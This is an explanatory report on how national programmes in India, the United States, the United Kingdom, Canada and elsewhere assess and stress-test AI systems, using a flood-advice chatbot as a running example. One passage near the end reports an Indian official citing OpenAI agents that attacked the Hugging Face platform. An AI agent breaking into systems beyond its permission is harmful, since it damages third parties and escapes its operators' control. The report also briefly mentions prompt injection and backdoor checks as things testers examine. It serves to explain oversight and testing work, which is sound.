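# Stress testing and risk assessment of AI systems by national programmes: what the methods measure

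## What national programmes test, and the terms they use

National AI testing programmes are the work that governments do, pay for or require to learn what an AI system can do, how it fails and how much harm a failure would cause. Officials can use the results to decide whether to release, buy, limit or withdraw a system. For example, a city's chatbot for emergency advice might name the right shelter every time in a demonstration. But in a flood it may face thousands of questions an hour about roads that closed ten minutes ago, many of them in a minority language that its training data barely cover, while somebody tries to trick it into sending people the wrong way.

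In a risk assessment of a chatbot, officials ask who will rely on it, what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. They can do this on paper before anyone builds the chatbot. In a stress test, testers put the working chatbot under adverse, rare or hostile conditions, such as a simulated surge of messages or a hired attacker, and record when and how it fails. Officials have to guess the failure rate if nobody runs these tests, and testers have no good way to tell which failures matter without a risk assessment. India's government funds the two separately. In *India Takes the Lead* (2025), IndiaAI, the division of the IT ministry that runs the country's AI mission, invited proposals for risk assessment under one theme and for stress-testing tools under another.

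### Models, systems and what testers look for

A *model* is the trained AI component alone. The flood chatbot's model is a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a large body of writing. The city probably rents it from a developer. The *system* is the model plus everything around it, including the city's instructions, the live list of shelters, the filter on incoming messages, and the staff who take over hard cases. One model may be used in hundreds of systems, so a good score for the model is weak evidence about how well any one of them works. For example, the chatbot can still send families to a locked school if nobody has updated the list of shelters.

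A *capability* is what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, such as writing code that breaks into a city's water controls. *Propensity* is what the model tends to do when nobody has told it to, such as inventing an address for a shelter when the list doesn't give one. A high level of one doesn't imply a high level of the other. A model may be able to write the attack code but never do so in ordinary use, while a much weaker model may often invent addresses.

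*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's capability, through better prompts, extra tools, more attempts or more computing power. The better the elicitation, the stronger the evidence a negative result provides that the model lacks the capability. If a tester asks for attack code twice and gives up, the model may still be able to write it.

A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or a filter that blocks any evacuation advice that conflicts with the official list. Testers who want to measure capability often need to test without safeguards. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that developers frequently give the US government's testing centre models with safeguards reduced or removed. Tests of these models measure roughly the capability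 an attacker would have after defeating the safeguards, and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter problems.

Official terms do not always match the usage above, or each other. NIST (2025), the US national standards institute, provides a glossary for ARIA, its pilot evaluation with human testers. The glossary defines a capability as the "expected functionality" of an application (roughly what "system" means above), which is closer to a product specification than to the most a system can do. Under its definition of a guardrail, an application commits a violation if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so a flood chatbot fails if it leaks a resident's address or refuses to name a shelter. The glossary uses "stress testing" as part of its definition of red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Engineers use "stress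 testing" far more broadly, to cover heat, load and broken parts as well as deliberate attacks.

### Risk, and NIST's four functions

In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the institute's AI Risk Management Framework, risk is the "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST allows for good consequences as well as bad ones. It calls negative risk a function of harm and likelihood and fixes no formula, but the simplest choice is to multiply, and an invented example for the chatbot shows what a test contributes. Suppose a serious flood comes once in ten years, 20,000 people then ask the chatbot for advice, 2 per cent of them get a dangerous answer, and one in ten of those acts on it:

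0.1 floods a year × 20,000 people × 0.02 × 0.1 = 4 people in danger a year, on average.

A stress test can supply only the 2 per cent. The frequency of floods, the number of people asking and the share who follow bad advice have to come from weather records, usage data and studies of how people behave. A tenfold error in any one of these changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in the test. The average also hides how unevenly the harm is spread, with nobody harmed in most years and 40 people harmed in one night.

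*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards and other mitigations. If a filter stops three-quarters of the dangerous answers, the figure falls from four people a year to one, which is the residual risk. Whether that is acceptable is a separate decision, which NIST leaves to the organisation, sector rules and the law without prescribing a level of risk tolerance. NIST also warns that laboratory results may differ from the risks that emerge in real use, that tests early in development may give different answers from later ones, and that being unable to measure a risk properly does not mean the risk is high or low.

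The framework divides the work into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes in detail. Organisations may carry them out in almost any order.

- Govern: the organisation decides who answers for the system, how much risk it will tolerate, how it keeps an inventory of its AI and how it retires a system safely. This function runs through the other three.
- Map: staff describe the setting. For the flood chatbot they would record the users, the languages, the parts that come from other companies, and the likelihood and size of each possible harm. They should then know enough for a first go/no-go decision.
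- Measure: testers examine the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, under conditions similar to those of its real use, and report how uncertain their results are. They also document the risks that they cannot measure.
- Manage: the organisation acts on what it has learned and keeps watch. It may recalibrate the system, add controls or remove it from use.

In NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework, most of a risk assessment falls under "map", and stress tests fall under "measure". One item under "measure" is close to a pass mark. It calls for a demonstration that the system's residual risk stays within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. However, the organisation sets that tolerance itself. In August 2026, NIST was revising the 2023 version of the framework.

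### Stress tests in engineering and banking

Engineers load a girder or an aircraft wing beyond its normal load to see how much margin it has and where it fails. Car crash tests are a familiar public version. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards.

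Bank supervisors apply the same idea to balance sheets. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, devises a hypothetical severe recession with mass unemployment and a collapse in property prices, then estimates how much each large bank would lose. After those losses, a bank should still have common equity (roughly, its shareholders' own money) worth at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with a larger projected fall in capital generally has to hold a larger capital buffer, and a bank that uses part of its buffer faces limits on dividends and share buybacks.

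A bank stress test has a scenario, a loss estimate, a pass mark and a consequence. Tests of AI can fairly be judged on the same four parts: the conditions the testers set, how much harm they estimated, what result would have counted as a failure, and what happens to a system that fails.

Bank stress tests have an advantage over AI tests because losses and capital are both measured in money, so the supervisor can subtract one from the other. An AI test more often produces a failure rate or a score, which someone still has to translate into harm to people. NIST lists the lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk among the field's open problems. Its own framework covers the scenario reasonably well through mapping and asks for measurement, but leaves the pass mark to the user. NIST advises stopping development and deployment where a system poses unacceptable risk, but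 the framework is voluntary, so it cannot require this.

### The bodies that test

The main national bodies differ a great deal in what they can do with a finding. Some can only publish it or pass it to a developer, while others can keep a product off the market.

| Body | Country or bloc | Founded | What it tests or has others test | Legal power, and yearly budget where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
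| IndiaAI and its Safety Institute | India | Mission 2024; institute announced 2025 | Funds research and tools for risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection | Funds projects; does not license systems |
| NIST and its centre, CAISSI | United States | 1901; centre 2023 | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities of models; foreign models | Voluntary agreements with developers; centre $10 million |
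| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | United Kingdom | 2023 | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards of the most advanced models | Access by agreement; about $80 million |
| AI Verify Foundation and the media and communications regulator, IMDA | Singapore | 2023; 2016 | Publish testing toolkits; support tests of finished applications | Voluntary |
| Treasury Board | Canada | 1867; directive on automated decisions 2019 | Has federal departments assess their automated decision systems by questionnaire | Binding on federal departments |
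| Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator | China | 2014 in its present form | Has providers assess public generative AI services before launch | Binding on providers |
| AI Office | European Union | 2024 | General-purpose models, and their providers' own risk assessments | Binding; power to fine model providers from August 2026 |

Both budget figures are based on one ABC News report, which puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That implies roughly $80 million for the UK. Neither body can compel a developer to submit a model. Canada's Treasury Board has binding rules, but they apply only to the government's own departments.

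Unlike the British and American institutes, India's has a "hub and spoke" model. IndiaAI set it up so that universities, research bodies and private partners take on projects around a small centre, with an emphasis on Indian datasets, languages and social conditions. That emphasis is highly relevant to a flood chatbot that has to work in a minority language.

NIST also does a good deal of testing outside its centre, including ARIA and the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the latter grades models on data reserved for the purpose. NIST also lists an agreement under which the centre helps the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement, so a developer can lose a sale because of a test that has no legal force.

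### Three names for one American centre

The American centre has had three names in three years, and its reports circulate under all of them. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) lists the institute's tasks as developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers.

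On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the centre inside NIST but changed what it looks for. The centre would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would assess foreign systems for hidden backdoors and malign influence. A biased benefits system, for instance, has no obvious place on this list. The centre would also represent American interests abroad against what the department called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

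The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump had signed an order, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, which presumably explains the new name. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", so this time the work did not change on paper.

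Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Donald Trump's order uses "Super Intelligence" more broadly, to cover the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. A simple text classifier would therefore qualify if it fell under the existing definition. Agencies do not have to alter historical documents, so older evaluations may keep the name CAISI.

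NIST also has a separate group, the AI Safety Consortium, which started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. It dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, as The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reported, and is now the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a membership body with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. This change was separate from the centre's renaming, though the two are easy to confuse.

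## How a test is scoped

Suppose testers report that 2 per cent of the flood chatbot's answers are dangerous. Before the test, they had to choose what to examine, which harm to look for, what stress to apply, what access to ask for, how much elicitation to attempt, what to measure and what to compare the result with. Other choices could have produced 0.2 per cent or 20 per cent from the same chatbot. The choices also constrain one another. For example, testers who examine only the rented model can't find out what happens when the live list of shelters goes offline, because the model on its own has no list.

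### Seven choices behind one number

The results of testing a model alone apply, at least roughly, to every product that uses it. Testing the whole system gives a much better guide to how often families will get a wrong address, but those results may go out of date as soon as the city changes its filter or the developer updates the model.

News reports can make it hard to tell what a test examined. NDTV Profit's *India Uses AI To Stress-Test Nearly 500 Government Apps For Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an exercise by CERT-In, India's computer emergency team. Over about a month, CERT-In used nine or ten open-source models and one or two Indian ones to look for security flaws in government software. Because AI was the testing tool, the exercise produced little evidence about how well the government's own AI systems behave.

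Testers also need to define the harm. A chatbot that refuses every question gets a perfect score if they count only directions to a closed shelter, but fails completely if they also count withheld advice. Some harms are too dangerous or too private to test directly, so testers use a harmless stand-in, as NIST does in its ARIA pilot. They then have to assume that a system's failures on the stand-in predict its failures in the real case.

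Testers learn most from conditions that are plausible but severe enough to separate good systems from bad ones. Almost every system will pass under mild stress and fail under extreme stress, so testing at those levels doesn't help a city choose between two chatbots. Testers should also consider combining stresses. The chatbot may cope with a surge of messages and a missing shelter list separately, but in a real flood both are likely to happen on the same night.

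The testers' access determines which explanations of the chatbot's behaviour they can check. Through the public chat window they see only the final answer, so if the chatbot declines to help an attacker, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. With the city's cooperation, they can read the logs, switch off the filter and disconnect the shelter list. They still can't inspect the rented model's internals unless its developer agrees.

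The effect of elicitation is easy to underestimate. Say that a certain trick gets the chatbot to reveal a resident's address in 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92, or 92 per cent.

A success rate means very little without the number of attempts. For the same attack, one tester could report a 5 per cent success rate per attempt and another a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, and both would be right if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from failures, which pushes the 92 per cent figure up, while some defences block a given trick every time, which pushes it down.

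An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in one language. Suppose a chatbot is asked 1,900 questions in Hindi and 100 in Santali, a language of eastern India, and gives 19 dangerous answers in Hindi and 21 in Santali. The overall rate of dangerous answers is 2 per cent, but the rate is 1 per cent in Hindi and 21 per cent in Santali. With only 100 questions, the Santali figure is uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 30 per cent.

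Finally, the city needs a comparison to judge whether 2 per cent is good or bad. The figure looks good if staff on the old telephone line gave dangerous advice 5 per cent of the time, but bad if last year's chatbot did so 1 per cent of the time. Comparing it with the same chatbot's rate on a quiet day shows how much of the problem comes from the stress. The city could also set a limit in advance, which is the closest equivalent to the pass mark in a bank stress test.

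### IndiaAI's call for stress-testing tools

In October 2025 IndiaAI made some of these choices for its applicants and left others open. IndiaAI, in its *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, invited Indian universities, research bodies, start-ups and companies to build tools that show how AI systems behave during natural disasters, cyber-attacks, data corruption and disruption to operations. Each proposal must cover at least two of four areas:

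- Data and model behaviour: how the system copes with inputs unlike its training data, noisy audio, partly hidden images, messages that mix languages, and known tricks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model will read).
- System and operations: what happens in a surge of traffic, when the model or a data feed stops responding, or when a device is short of computing power, electricity or signal. Testers can cause these faults on purpose.
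- Safety and fairness: how often the system produces harmful or non-compliant output, how groups such as small language communities fare when conditions change, and how bad the worst case is.
- Security and privacy: whether attackers can extract private data, copy the model by questioning it repeatedly, or misuse the system in other ways.

IndiaAI also ruled out three kinds of proposal: ordinary IT load testing that ignores how the AI behaves, academic concept notes without a usable set of tools, and one-off benchmarks that nobody can reuse. A benchmark that other teams could run on new systems would presumably qualify. A load test of the flood chatbot would show whether it keeps replying at 10,000 messages a minute. But the chatbot could pass even if its replies got worse because the city had a smaller, cheaper model handle the overflow.

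The two-area rule is loose. Eleven combinations of areas satisfy it, and two funded tools could have no area in common. A tool that covered power cuts and minority languages thoroughly but never attacked the chatbot would still count as a stress test under this call. An official who reads that a system passed needs to know which areas the test covered.

IndiaAI described the stress conditions in some detail and asked for clear reporting of worst cases. It did not say how much elicitation is enough, what to compare results with or what counts as failure. It also did not offer access to any government system. It encourages joint applications and judges proposals partly on evidence of partnerships, so a team that wants to test a real public service probably has to find an agency willing to let outsiders try to make its chatbot fail. IndiaAI expects stress tests to provide evidence of residual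 risk, but they can supply only one of the figures needed to estimate it.

### What ₹1 crore can build

The grant is at most ₹1 crore (10 million rupees, or roughly $110,000) for one year. IndiaAI doesn't supply computing power or pay for servers, workstations or laptops. Teams may spend up to 5 per cent of the budget on overheads, 5 per cent on contingencies and 10 per cent on travel. A team with the full grant that used all three allowances would have ₹80 lakh (8 million rupees) left for the work.

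One way to spend ₹80 lakh, using invented prices, is to hire three engineers at ₹20 lakh each and spend the other ₹20 lakh on model use and on paying speakers of minority languages to write and grade the questions. If one reply from a model costs ₹1, running 10,000 questions 20 times each on five chatbots costs ₹10 lakh, half of that ₹20 lakh.

A good team could probably build a working test harness on this budget, for perhaps one public service in two or three languages. The software would send altered inputs to a system, break parts of it on command and record the answers. The team could not realistically hire specialist attackers for months, run large trials with the public or match the elicitation of a well-funded national institute. The grant would also not cover maintenance after the first year. New ways of attacking language models appear all the time, so an unmaintained harness would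 soon be testing for old ones.

The cap is about one ten-thousandth of the IndiaAI Mission's ₹10,372 crore budget, and the stress-testing teams have to find their own computing capacity. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) puts the mission's spending on computing capacity at about ₹4,563 crore and reports that 237 projects had used its subsidised computing by August 2026.

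Grantees keep the intellectual property, but government bodies can obtain a free licence for non-commercial use, which would let a state disaster agency run the harness. IndiaAI also reserves the right to take over ownership without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty", which may discourage a company that hopes to sell its tool. Grantees must send IndiaAI progress reports at least every six months but do not have to publish their results, so a team could find serious failures in a public service without the public hearing about them.

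### What the second funding round produced

Stress testing was already one of five themes in IndiaAI's second funding round, which opened in December 2024. The government press release *Opportunity for Indian Academic and R&D Institutes, Startups, Autonomous bodies & Companies* (Press Information Bureau, 2024) describes the aim as tools to evaluate "how AI models perform under extreme scenarios" and to build trust in AI for critical applications. The later call covers whole systems, which suits public services better. Building trust is an odd aim for a stress test, because a fair test of a bad system should reduce trust in it.

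The round attracted more than 400 proposals, and on 7 October 2025 the government announced five winners. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists them by theme, but the themes do not match those IndiaAI had advertised.

| Theme | Advertised in December 2024? | Projects selected in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
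| Watermarking and labelling | Yes | None |
| Ethical AI frameworks | Yes | None |
| Risk assessment and management | Yes | None |
| Stress-testing tools | Yes | None |
| Deepfake detection | Yes | Saakshya; AI Vishleshak; a real-time detector of faked voices |
| Bias mitigation | No | A study of gender bias in language models for agriculture |
| Penetration testing and evaluation | No | Anvil |

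IndiaAI selected nothing under either the stress-testing or the risk-assessment theme. Bias mitigation had been a theme of the first round, while penetration testing had not appeared in either round. In its announcement, IndiaAI gave no reason for the change. The committee may have relabelled a stress-testing proposal, or it may have found none good enough. An unfilled theme would explain why IndiaAI issued a separate, much more detailed call for stress-testing tools in the same month.

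Anvil comes closest to a stress test. Globals ITES, a private company, is developing it with IIIT Dharwad, a technical institute in Karnataka, to penetration-test large language models and other generative AI. In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a system and report how they did it. Such a test could show the city whether an attacker can steal residents' addresses from the flood chatbot, but not what the chatbot tells people when the shelter list goes offline. Of the four areas in the October call, Anvil probably covers security well, data and model behaviour in part, and little else.

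Little seems to have changed since. *From cybersecurity to cancer care* (Bose, 2025) reported in December 2025 that all thirteen projects, eight from the first round and five from the second, were still under development. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) listed risk assessment and stress testing among the topics on which IndiaAI was evaluating further projects. However, the magazine counted only eight projects under way, so the passage may predate the October 2025 selection.

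According to Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission*, the IT minister gave parliament the same total of thirteen projects in July 2026. His list of the areas they cover includes risk assessment but not stress testing. None of the thirteen has risk assessment as its official theme, so he may have meant a first-round project on governance testing or algorithm auditing.

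On 7 October 2026, exactly a year after the selection, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, still put the number of projects at thirteen. He said it would grow once the government had formally set up the AI Safety Institute (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). If his count is up to date, the stress-testing call has not yet led to a project. None of these officials reported a finished stress-testing tool or any results from Anvil.

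### Broad and narrow scopes

CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the American centre at NIST, works chiefly on cyber, biological and chemical harms, a much narrower set than the Indian call covers. An AI that sends a family to a locked school is outside its scope. The four areas of the Indian call cover whether a system stays reliable, fair and secure, so they mostly leave out whether it can write an attack on a power grid.

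A narrow scope makes sense for harms that are severe and hard to learn from afterwards. A city can fix a chatbot that gives out wrong addresses once people complain, but a government can't wait for an engineered pandemic to find out that a model was able to help with one. Capability results also carry over from product to product, because anyone who defeats the safeguards in one may get at the same underlying model. Testers can also score some of these capabilities cleanly, especially in cybersecurity, where they can check whether a model broke into a test computer. In biology, testers can't let a model help make a real pathogen, so they have to rely on questions and stand-in tasks.

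The argument for a broad scope is that most failures in public services are mundane and depend on local conditions, so an American test of chemical knowledge would not detect them. According to *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, no Indian body is devoted solely to testing the models that reach Indian users, so officials can't independently check whether a model works in Indian languages and settings.

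Universities and companies have begun to fill the gap. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI have launched a platform to test AI on Indian accents, dialects, documents and legal reasoning, and on safety. Ayush quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, as saying that India has not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". The new platform may weaken his point if its safety tests are sound and other researchers adopt them.

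Breadth has drawbacks too. A team with ₹1 crore that covers all four areas will cover each of them thinly, and it will have no obvious way to combine a leak of private data, a power cut and a biased answer into one score. The scope also misses some of the dangers that worry Indian officials. None of the four areas clearly covers an agent that breaks into another company's computers, yet Shrivastava referred to the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as well as to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, when he called for proper guardrails.

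How a government should divide its money depends partly on probabilities that nobody knows well. Suppose a benefits chatbot misleads 2 per cent of its 10 million users each year, or 200,000 people, and an attack planned with AI could harm 10 million people at once. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number of victims is 1,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected number is 200,000, the same as for the chatbot, and the victims may suffer far worse than a delayed payment. While estimates of the chance vary this widely, focusing tests on either risk is defensible.

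India could leave testing for dangerous capabilities to the American and British institutes and spend its own money on testing languages and public services, which foreign testers have little reason to examine. That would work only if those institutes shared their findings, and it would leave India dependent on them for sensitive uses. The Hindustan Times article similarly argues that the armed forces should not have to rely on the seller's own tests of a system that may inform decisions about the use of force. India's Defence Research and Development Organisation has already started work with a narrower scope. In June 2026, its *Expression of Interest (EoI) for Development of a Comprehensive Vulnerability Assessment Framework* (2026) sought a developer for a framework to assess the vulnerabilities of large language models.

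## Questionnaires and impact assessments

Canada's federal departments have to assess their automated decision systems with a questionnaire. Staff answer questions about what the system will decide, whom it will affect and what data it will use, and a formula turns their answers into a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation in May 2026.

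The Canadian rules cover systems that make or support administrative decisions, so they probably wouldn't apply to the flood chatbot. They would cover software that screens applications for a disability benefit, such as a system that approves the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to an officer.

### Who answers the questions

The department that wants the system also assesses it. The department must name the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, and the Secretariat recommends that the assessment team know the service, its users, the data and the design of the software. The team must consult the department's lawyers before anyone builds or buys the system. The Secretariat also tells teams to involve privacy officials and specialists in diversity and inclusion. Staff should have documents ready to support their answers, but they only have to produce them if asked.

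Some of the questions are about the project, such as why the department wants to automate and whether the system will serve disadvantaged groups. Others cover whether the software can explain its outputs, whether a decision is reversible, how long its effects last and whether the data include personal information. The mitigation questions cover the people the team consulted, data quality checks, audit trails, privacy protections and how an applicant can challenge a decision.

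Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase to learn which duties to plan for. They complete it again just before the system goes into production to check that the answers still describe what they built. They publish this second version in English and French, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### From answers to an impact level

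Each answer carries points. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers add up to a separate score of at most 77. The last column below gives invented scores for the benefits software.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
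| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 98 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 52 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 | 60 |

If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, the department takes 15 per cent off the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The benefits software has 60 mitigation points out of 77, or 77.9 per cent, so it gets no reduction:

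98 ÷ 169 = 58.0 per cent.

A score of up to 25 per cent puts a system at Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50 per cent at Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 per cent at Level III (high), and 76 per cent or more at Level IV (very high). The benefits software is therefore at Level III.

Now suppose the team changes one mitigation answer and gains two points, perhaps by promising an audit trail. Two points is about the average value of a mitigation question. The mitigation score rises to 62 out of 77, or 80.5 per cent, and the reduction applies:

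98 × 0.85 = 83.3, and 83.3 ÷ 169 = 49.3 per cent.

The software is now at Level II. The audit trail may be worth having, but it seems unlikely to have turned a high-impact system into a moderate one. Under this rule, mitigation points lower the score only if a team has at least 62, and points beyond 62 don't lower it further. The reduction moves a system from Level III to Level II if its raw score is between 87 and 99, and from Level IV to Level III if it is between 129 and 149.

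Risk answers can have the same effect near a boundary. A system with 84 points is at Level II, and one with 87 is at Level III. The average risk question is worth 2.6 points, and the question about the type of decision is worth up to eight. The published bands also have small gaps between them because they use whole percentages. For example, 85 points is 50.3 per cent, which falls between Level II and Level III, so the result depends on rounding.

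Scores from different years are not comparable. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, reported that the team at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat regards the assessment as a work in progress and has changed the scoring method over time. In 2024 the Secretariat was using 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

### What follows from the level

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the level determines how much a department must do before and while it uses the system. At every level, the department must release its final assessment before production. Other duties that apply at every level include consulting lawyers, testing the system, monitoring its outcomes and giving people a way to challenge its decisions.

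Other requirements depend on the score. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* makes peer review compulsory at Levels II, III and IV. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions also depend on the level. Even at Level IV, a department may use a system if it meets the conditions. Meeting them does not lower the level, which a department can change only by completing a new assessment with updated information.

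Departments have few duties for systems at the lowest impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials manage a workload of claims gave it a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. That put it at Level I, where the department needed no peer review, public notice or analysis of how the system affects different groups. The mitigation score was well short of the 62 points now needed for a reduction, but a reduction would not have changed the level because the raw score was already so low.

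### What the score leaves out

The score measures how much exposure a department declares and which controls it plans, not how the system behaves. Benefits software that wrongly rejects 2 per cent of eligible applicants can get the same score as software that wrongly rejects 20 per cent, because the team may have no error rate to report when it fills in the form. The directive also requires testing, but a bad result changes the level only if staff revise their answers.

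The Canadian tool adds up points for many features of a project, so the level also does not measure risk in NIST's sense of probability combined with consequences. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and no other points, would have 60 points, or 35.5 per cent, which is Level II. A system with the maximum for data alone would have 55 points and also be at Level II. No real system would score like this, but a system with grave effects and simple data can get a lower level than most people would expect.

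A questionnaire can find problems that no test of the software would reveal, such as that the department lacks legal authority to automate the decision, or that a rejected applicant has nobody to appeal to. It is also cheap, and staff can complete it while the design is still easy to change. It is a sensible way to decide how much testing a system needs, as long as nobody treats the score as a test result.

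### India's tools

India has been trying to develop tools for similar judgements. In its second funding round, IndiaAI asked for risk management tools that would make AI safer to deploy in public services. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the tools also had to address risks that cross sectors and contain a failure in one sector before it affected others. Canada's questionnaire scores one system at a time, so it could easily miss the danger of a benefits office, a hospital and a bank all relying on the same faulty identity check.

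IndiaAI left that theme unfilled, so the closest projects are two from the first round. Track-LLM is a framework for testing whether a large language model is suitable for a particular application. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, an Indian university, is developing it with the technical arm of the telecommunications department. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's *TRACK-LLM* gives five things to evaluate:

- Traceability: whether someone can follow the inputs, outputs and steps behind an answer.
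- Transparency: whether the people concerned can understand how the system behaves and where its limits are.
- Risk assessment: what could go wrong in this particular use.
- Contextual understanding: whether the system takes account of the setting in which someone asks a question.
- Knowledge validation: whether the information it gives is reliable.

A team could assess the first three properties largely from documents, but would have to run the system to check the last two properly. Track-LLM may therefore become part questionnaire and part test. Its focus on applications is a good choice, because the same mistake can do far more damage in a health adviser than in a writing assistant.

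IndiaAI selected Track-LLM in October 2024, and it was still under development in August 2026. Indian officials can't yet use it to find out whether a benefits chatbot, for example, is safe to launch. The university has announced no scoring rule, pass mark or results, and it warns people not to treat the project as official certification.

*ParakhAI*, from the civic technology group CivicDataLab, describes an open-source framework that involves affected people in auditing systems that directly or indirectly influence benefits, punishments or opportunities. The plan is a continuous cycle of public consultation, development, deployment and assessment, with ways for citizens to report discrimination, exclusion and unfair treatment.

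Applicants may notice problems that officials would not think to ask about. For instance, the benefits software might reject seasonal workers because its form allows only one employer. But people without a phone, internet access or confidence in the official language are the hardest to consult, which biases participation. CivicDataLab wants to address this by adapting its methods to differences in language, region and digital literacy. It has a platform but has not presented results from a completed audit, so it is too early to say whether the method finds failures or leads to fixes.

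The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer to parliament, included "self-assessment checklists for innovators" in the work of IndiaAI's safety programme. The titles of the eight projects listed in the same answer do not mention checklists.

### How India plans to classify risk

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that the IT ministry set up, sort risks by kind, and India doesn't yet have an equivalent of Canada's four levels. The six categories are malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. The committee also singled out children and women as groups that need special protection.

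These categories help a department think of what might go wrong, but they don't measure how serious it would be. A biased benefits system falls under bias and discrimination whether it affects 50 applicants or 5 million. The committee therefore recommended a separate framework to assess and classify risks in India's own social and economic conditions. It wanted evidence of real harm to inform the framework, and proposed a national database to which organisations could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. The database would give officials a record of how often the feared harms happen, which a questionnaire does not provide.

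The guidelines currently rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. A low-risk application might need only basic transparency reporting and a way for users to complain, while a high-risk one in health or finance might need more. The Press Information Bureau (2025) said in December that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". That is strong wording, since the guidelines set no threshold for high risk and recommend against a separate AI law for now. A sector regulator could still restrict a system under its existing powers.

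The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) still listed the new framework as a short-term task in February 2026. In April the government set up a group of ministries to coordinate AI policy, as the guidelines had recommended. Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body to Steer National Strategy* (2026) reported that the group will sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The categories will be based on whether the data, skills and laws are in place and whether the labour market can adjust.

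A system can be ready for use and still be risky. The benefits software might have plentiful data, trained staff and clear legal authority, and still do great harm whenever it wrongly rejects someone. If the group looks only at readiness, it could put this software under "deploy" and a harmless translation tool under "defer" because too few staff know how to use the tool.

The same group was still working on the risk framework in June 2026. Business Standard's *On the anvil* quoted officials who expected it to include rules for developers, a controlled environment for testing new services and emergency powers to stop a particular tool. The emergency powers would make the framework much stronger than the guidelines, if they are kept in the final version.

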